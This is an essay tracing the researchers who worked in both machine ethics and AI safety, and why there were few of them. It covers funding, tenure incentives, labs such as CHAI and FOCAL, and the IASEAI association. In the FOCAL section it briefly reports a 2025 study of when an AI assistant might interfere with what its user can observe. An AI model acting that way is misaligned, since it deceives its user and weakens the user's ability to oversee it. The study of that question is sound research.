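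Freedman studied computer science, neuroscience and philosophy, worked on the kidney exchange software under Conitzer, and in 2019 began a doctorate at Berkeley under Russell. In 2020, Freedman and two Berkeley colleagues won the best paper award at a workshop on AI safety for a paper on a mistake machines can make when they learn from people's choices. Suppose a robot sees a nurse bring a patient water and infers that the patient prefers water to juice. If the ward had run out of juice, the robot has learned something false, because it assumed the nurse could have brought juice.

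Freedman therefore published separately in each field between 2015 and 2020, whereas Conitzer qualified through a single project. Freedman also kept working on disagreement. In a Stanford talk, summarised in CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), she discussed the problems that arise when a chatbot learns from several people instead of one.

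Oesterheld moved in the other direction, from AI safety to machine ethics. From 2016 to 2018 he was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could go badly wrong, and he joined the Duke team afterwards. He then did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was assistant director of Conitzer's new laboratory. He is now a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, he works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, on improving how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check. Many moral questions are of this kind, but his examples come from alignment theory, safety strategy and decision theory. The reason to count him as a machine ethics researcher is his year in the Duke team, and he is not an author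 of any publication the team lists.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Russell, is now an associate professor at MIT. His group works on aligning AI systems with the values of "society as a whole" as well as those of their users. He has no confirmed publication in machine ethics, but unlike most of the other successors, he can supervise doctoral students.

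CHAI itself trained or employed several people who worked on moral questions. CHAI's *Our People*, parts of which are out of date, lists three:

- Justin Svegliato, a research scientist, has worked on making autonomous systems comply with ethical theories such as utilitarianism and Kant's. This is machine ethics in its most traditional form, at a centre for AI safety.
- Thomas Krendl Gilbert took a Berkeley doctorate in "Machine Ethics and Epistemology" between 2015 and 2021. Despite the title, his work is mostly about democratic control over how people develop AI, which is closer to AI ethics.
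- Vael Gates, a cognitive scientist, asked people to settle problems in which several individuals wanted different things. Gates and colleagues hoped to establish what people consider fair, as a standard for judging future AI systems.

### Arrivals by other routes

Dan Hendrycks came to machine ethics from machine learning. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2018 to 2022, worked on how models handle unfamiliar situations, and now directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2020 he and six colleagues released the ETHICS benchmark, which tests whether language models can predict people's moral judgments. It is a large collection of short scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. For example, a model might have to judge whether "she was asleep" is a reasonable excuse for a nurse who skipped the insulin of the care robot's patient.

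Andrew Critch was one of the six. He already had a post in AI safety, and the benchmark counts as a machine ethics publication, so he qualifies as having worked in both fields.

Philosophers also entered the field. Iason Gabriel's 2020 paper on alignment, written at DeepMind, is about which moral principles a machine should follow, so he worked in both fields through a single project, as Conitzer did. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher now at Carnegie Mellon, has written with Gabriel about the norms that chatbots should observe, and on her own about existential risk from AI. At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell leads work on the character and values of Claude, the company's chatbot. Whatever the company's staff call this work, it is machine ethics because it tries to give a chatbot good judgment about honesty and harm.

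Successors cannot be expected to meet the 2015–2020 time limit, so the table applies the same test to later years as well.

| Person | Machine ethics | AI safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel Freedman | Kidney exchange study (2018, 2020) | Paper on learning from choices (2020) | Qualifies |
| Andrew Critch | ETHICS benchmark (2020) | Research scientist at CHAI | Qualifies |
| Dan Hendrycks | ETHICS benchmark (2020) | Doctoral research on reliability (2018–2022) | Qualifies |
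| Iason Gabriel | Paper on values and alignment (2020) | The same paper | Qualifies on one project |
| Justin Svegliato | Systems that follow ethical theories | Research scientist at CHAI | Qualifies, after 2020 |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Norms for chatbots (2023) | Work on existential risk | Qualifies, after 2020 |
| Amanda Askell | Character and values of Claude | Post at Anthropic | Qualifies, after 2020 |
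| Vael Gates | Study of fairness between several people | Work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Borderline |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Member of the Duke team (2018–19) | Researcher, Center on Long-Term Risk (2016–2018) | Weak |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Doctorate, mostly on democratic control (2015–2021) | Doctoral student at CHAI | Weak |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | None confirmed | Associate professor at MIT working on alignment | Does not qualify |

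The go-betweens therefore had about as many successors as there were go-betweens, which is a small number given how enormously safety research grew after 2020. Nearly all of these successors work at safety organisations, AI companies or university alignment groups. Machine ethicists who moved towards safety brought their questions with them, but few safety researchers joined a machine ethics group. Any explanation has to account for both the small number and this imbalance.

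### Tenure and the cost of mixing fields

Wallach and colleagues put much of the blame on universities. They wrote that colleges praise work across disciplines but reward few people for doing it, so it often falls to older scholars who have already earned tenure through specialised research. Conitzer's career fits this description. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, Duke promoted him straight from assistant to full professor in 2011. He won his FLI grant four years later. Russell, Selman, Rossi and Price were also established professors by then. The Hastings organisers invited a few promising young researchers to the workshops, but called this a symbolic response to the problem.

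Grant reviewers do seem to favour specialists. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals that researchers submitted to a national Australian grant scheme over five years. Applicants had to pick from 1,238 fields of research and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and her co-authors turned the answers into a score, *d*, which is 0 for a project in one field and 1 for an even mixture of very different fields. A project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. They estimated the probability of success as

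1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*)).

The formula gives a funding success rate of about 20 per cent for a project in one field, 17 per cent for a project with a score of 0.5 and 15 per cent for one with the maximum score. The pattern remained when they allowed for the main field, the university and the number of investigators. They could not tell whether reviewers were biased against proposals that mixed fields or those proposals were weaker.

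A researcher at the top of the scale is thus roughly a quarter less likely to get a grant than a specialist. That handicap is too small to explain by itself why so few people worked in both fields. Its size also depends on how different the fields are. A philosopher and a computer scientist who designed a care robot together would get a high score, but Conitzer and Rossi mostly combined voting theory with AI, as many computer scientists already did.

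Mixing fields also takes time. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) describes a study of about 900 scientists and their 30,000 articles. Leahey and her co-authors scored each article from 0 to 1 by the variety of fields in its references. A 0.1 rise in a scientist's score was associated with 7.7 per cent fewer articles over a career, but 6.9 per cent more citations. Citations were also less predictable, with more articles cited heavily and more cited rarely.

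The delay came mainly before review, when researchers had to learn unfamiliar ideas and make themselves understood. Interdisciplinary papers spent no longer under review than other papers, and the working papers that reached publication were more interdisciplinary than those that did not. The penalty was smaller for scientists who kept working with the same colleagues, as the Duke team's leaders did for years.

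Scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields published more than others. This gives young researchers a reason to work on machine ethics one year and AI safety the next without combining them. Such researchers would pass the test used here but bring nothing from one field to the other.

The drop in publications was very slightly larger for older scientists, but it also held among those within 13 years of their doctorate. Publishing less is a greater risk for someone applying for a first post than for a professor with tenure. Top-ranked American universities also tend to hire new faculty whose doctoral research was less interdisciplinary, even though their more interdisciplinary recruits go on to publish more.

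None of these studies is about AI, and the tracing counts against the careers explanation in one respect. Freedman, Hendrycks and Gates all did their mixed work as students, before they had any job security. They did it in or near safety organisations, where a paper that philosophers ignore does not end a career. Universities' preference for specialists better explains why few young machine ethicists took up safety than why safety researchers made the choices they did.

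### Grants that ended and grants that grew

Rossi saw FLI's 2015 programme as a remedy for this preference. In FLI's announcement of the grants, she praised the programme's emphasis on "safe AI and multidisciplinarity", which she said filled a gap in international funding. But the money was spread thinly across 37 teams, which received about $190,000 each on average for up to three years. Conitzer's $200,000 would come to about $67,000 a year over three years, for a team that included a computer scientist, a philosopher and a neuroscientist.

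The grant conditions encouraged small projects. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that finalists were told they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and that universities could take no more than 15 per cent for overheads. Several applicants considered withdrawing because applying seemed like too much work for the money. Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the grants, thought this might be one reason why the winners included relatively little research on deep learning.

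When the FLI money ran out, the Duke team turned to a different kind of funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which gave it $205,147 in 2018 for a project on using AI to improve human moral judgment. The team's FLI proposal had mentioned this aim only as a side benefit of building a machine that makes moral judgments. Now it was the main purpose, and it had little to do with AI safety.

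In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about $5.6 million over five years, some 28 times Conitzer's grant. A centre with that much money can admit doctoral students every year and keep them until they finish. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had named the FLI-funded research it found most promising. It listed transparency, robustness, estimates of uncertainty and forecasting, as well as three projects on learning human values, led by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, but did not mention Conitzer's or Rossi's projects.

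Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, went on to fund ways into the field as well as research. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* presents results from a survey the funder ran in 2023. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without being shown a list, and 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that it supported. University groups were the most common, at 25 per cent, followed by the careers service 80,000 Hours, at 20 per cent. The funder has an interest in such results, and people may overrate the influence of a group they enjoyed. Still, many people must have joined university groups for a quarter of respondents to name one.

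*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of technology and joins a campus group. The group reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums, many of whose members belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The student decides on a career in reducing risks from AI and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The paper identifies four activities that hold the field together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

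That student began with a general interest in ethics and could just as easily have become a machine ethicist, but there was no machine ethics club, careers adviser or prize to encourage that choice.

Of the 22 former members listed on CHAI's page, seven went to large AI or internet companies, five went to AI safety non-profits, and another five became university professors. Few other centres at the time could have offered a young researcher so many career options.

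Money and training explain the imbalance between the fields better than anything else. They are a weaker explanation for why safety funders did not pay for more machine ethics. The funders were willing to pay for it when it was called something else. Open Philanthropy, for example, helped pay for the 2023 workshop on social choice because its subject was alignment, and the participants used several ideas from moral AI.

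### From written rules to neural networks

Technical change made some of the machine ethicists' skills harder to use. In 2015, a machine ethicist could write "respect a refusal unless the patient's life is in danger" in a logical language and add it to a robot that chose its actions from an explicit list. A large language model has no such list. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody knows which of them to change to add a duty.

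The model was also trained on a great deal of moral argument. A researcher can ask it how it would treat a patient's refusal, which is essentially what Hendrycks and his colleagues did on a large scale. This requires experience with large models more than knowledge of logic, and the models soon became too expensive for most university departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that less than a decade ago an academic could have trained a language model on a handful of processors.

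This explains why the newer people in the table came from machine learning or joined companies, and why they seem unconnected to machine ethics, whose methods they rarely used. But it doesn't explain well why go-betweens in particular were scarce. Conitzer's and Rossi's methods were affected least, because companies trained chatbots on people's comparisons, which have to be combined somehow.

Written rules have also returned in a new form. A company that gives a chatbot a list of principles in ordinary English is working from the top down, and it has to decide what the chatbot should do when two principles conflict. Machine ethicists had already spent 20 years on that problem. Their questions became more practical with deep learning, even though it made their software obsolete.

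### Fairness and the conduct of companies

Many ethicists moved to other subjects at about the same time. Wallach and colleagues write that, after the first Hastings workshop, new concerns arose first about bias and transparency, then about the manipulation of voters through social media, and then about cyberwarfare. New organisations such as the Partnership on AI and AI Now published long reports on these subjects, and the Hastings group decided not to repeat what others were already covering in depth.

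By 2018, software was influencing decisions about bail, loans and hiring, and people could show that it had caused harm. Robots that had to decide whether to respect a patient's refusal were still mostly hypothetical, so philosophers who wanted to be useful had good reason to move to problems like bail software, where they could do more.

Some people changed direction without changing jobs. In one part of the Duke project, which led to a paper at the first AIES conference, researchers asked the public whether a person or a computer should make various decisions. This question comes before any question about how the computer should reason. Bass Connections reports early signs that people accept computers' decisions more readily once they have seen computers make similar ones, and the team planned to test this. Smitha Milli, who earned her doctorate at Berkeley and belonged to CHAI, went on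 to measure the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm.

The move also made working with both fields less comfortable. In 2015, most machine ethicists and safety researchers hadn't met each other. By the early 2020s, as Ahmed and colleagues note, people often presented AI safety and AI ethics as opponents, with safety researchers worried about extinction and ethicists about harms that AI was already causing. Anyone who worked with both groups risked looking disloyal to each.

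There is little sign that machine ethicists left the field in large numbers. AIES had almost as many machine ethics papers in 2019 as in 2018, although newcomers working on fairness took up more of the programme. These newcomers may have attracted students who would otherwise have chosen machine ethics, but no one has counted those students.

### Roles without salaries

Many of the positions that connected the fields were not jobs. Rossi sat on FLI's scientific advisory board while she worked elsewhere, and she and Price chaired parts of AIES for a year. Open Philanthropy noted with some concern that volunteers ran FLI entirely in 2015. The Hastings workshops ended in 2018. When people in such roles step down, they leave no vacancy for a younger person to fill and no students who have learned from them how to connect the fields.

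Wallach and colleagues recommended that foundations and governments pay for permanent research centres, including some devoted to making computer systems sensitive to human values, and fund as many approaches as possible. They also reported that companies wanted to hire applied ethicists but could not find enough with the right knowledge.

Demand therefore existed before supply, and companies eventually met part of it by employing philosophers such as Gabriel and Askell. These jobs offer a salary, colleagues and influence over a system that millions of people use. But a philosopher employed by one company is less free than Wallach was to bring rival groups together, and may not be able to publish everything.

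The lack of paid posts is a good explanation for why few researchers followed Wallach, Rossi and Price, who mainly brought people together, but it does not apply to Russell or Conitzer. Both had doctoral students throughout, and those students did follow them, as Freedman's career shows. The lack of posts therefore probably matters most for the organising part of the role.

### Conitzer's laboratory

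Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon in 2022 to lead the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). The Center for Emerging Risk Research gave $3 million to found the lab, and the Cooperative AI Foundation added $500,000 as its first major grant. Together they gave more than 17 times as much as FLI had given the Duke project. Conitzer also has courtesy or affiliate positions in philosophy, machine learning and business, and a part-time post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

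FOCAL's researchers study how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The subject is close to the Hastings group's example of digital assistants that negotiate for their owners. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Conitzer's worry that independent AI systems, which seldom interact now, will do so much more often. He also argued that computer science students need ethics, but that it is usually taught through high-level principles, which clash with the precision they need to write code.

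With that money and those appointments, the laboratory could train people in both fields. So far its research looks mainly like game theory. ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar* lists papers by Oesterheld, Conitzer and others on games in which players can simulate one another or forget what they knew earlier. One exception, from 2025, brought together two of the original go-betweens. Oesterheld, Conitzer, Russell and Scott Emmons studied when an AI assistant might interfere with what its user can observe, using a version of the game that Russell's group had invented to describe value alignment.

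Conitzer has also continued his research on moral judgments, with the Duke group and Hoda Heidari. The two kinds of work appear mostly in separate papers, the pattern Leahey found best for productivity. A student at FOCAL can therefore see a supervisor working in both fields but may learn only one.

The laboratory has a steadier supply of young people than the Duke team had. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes Emanuel Tewolde, one of Conitzer's doctoral students. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes Akash Agrawal, who worked on computational social choice in Delhi and now studies the safety of systems with several users at MATS. Agrawal did not work in machine ethics before taking up the problem that Conitzer and Rossi had worked on.

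### A new association

Russell is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, shortly before the French government hosted an AI summit. It met there again in February 2026. The proceedings are on AAAI's website, so Russell and AAAI, two of the connections between the two fields in 2015, are both involved again.

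The association is closer to what Wallach and Rossi did than FOCAL is. Roytburg and Miller published their map of co-authorship in the 2026 proceedings and describe the association's members as a community positioned between safety, ethics and alignment. Their paper starts on page 650, which suggests that the conference was much larger than the early workshops.

But the ethics in IASEAI's name is broader than machine ethics. Roytburg and Miller take ethics to mean research on present harms, social bias and flaws in how companies produce AI. IASEAI therefore brings safety researchers together with the people who criticised them in the early 2020s, which is probably the more urgent task. As at AIES, researchers who want machines to weigh moral considerations can submit papers, but they are a small group at a conference about other things.

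Researchers can meet at an annual conference, but it does not fund doctorates. Someone who wants to work in both fields still has to find a supervisor or an employer who will support both kinds of work, and in 2026 most of those who might are in AI safety.
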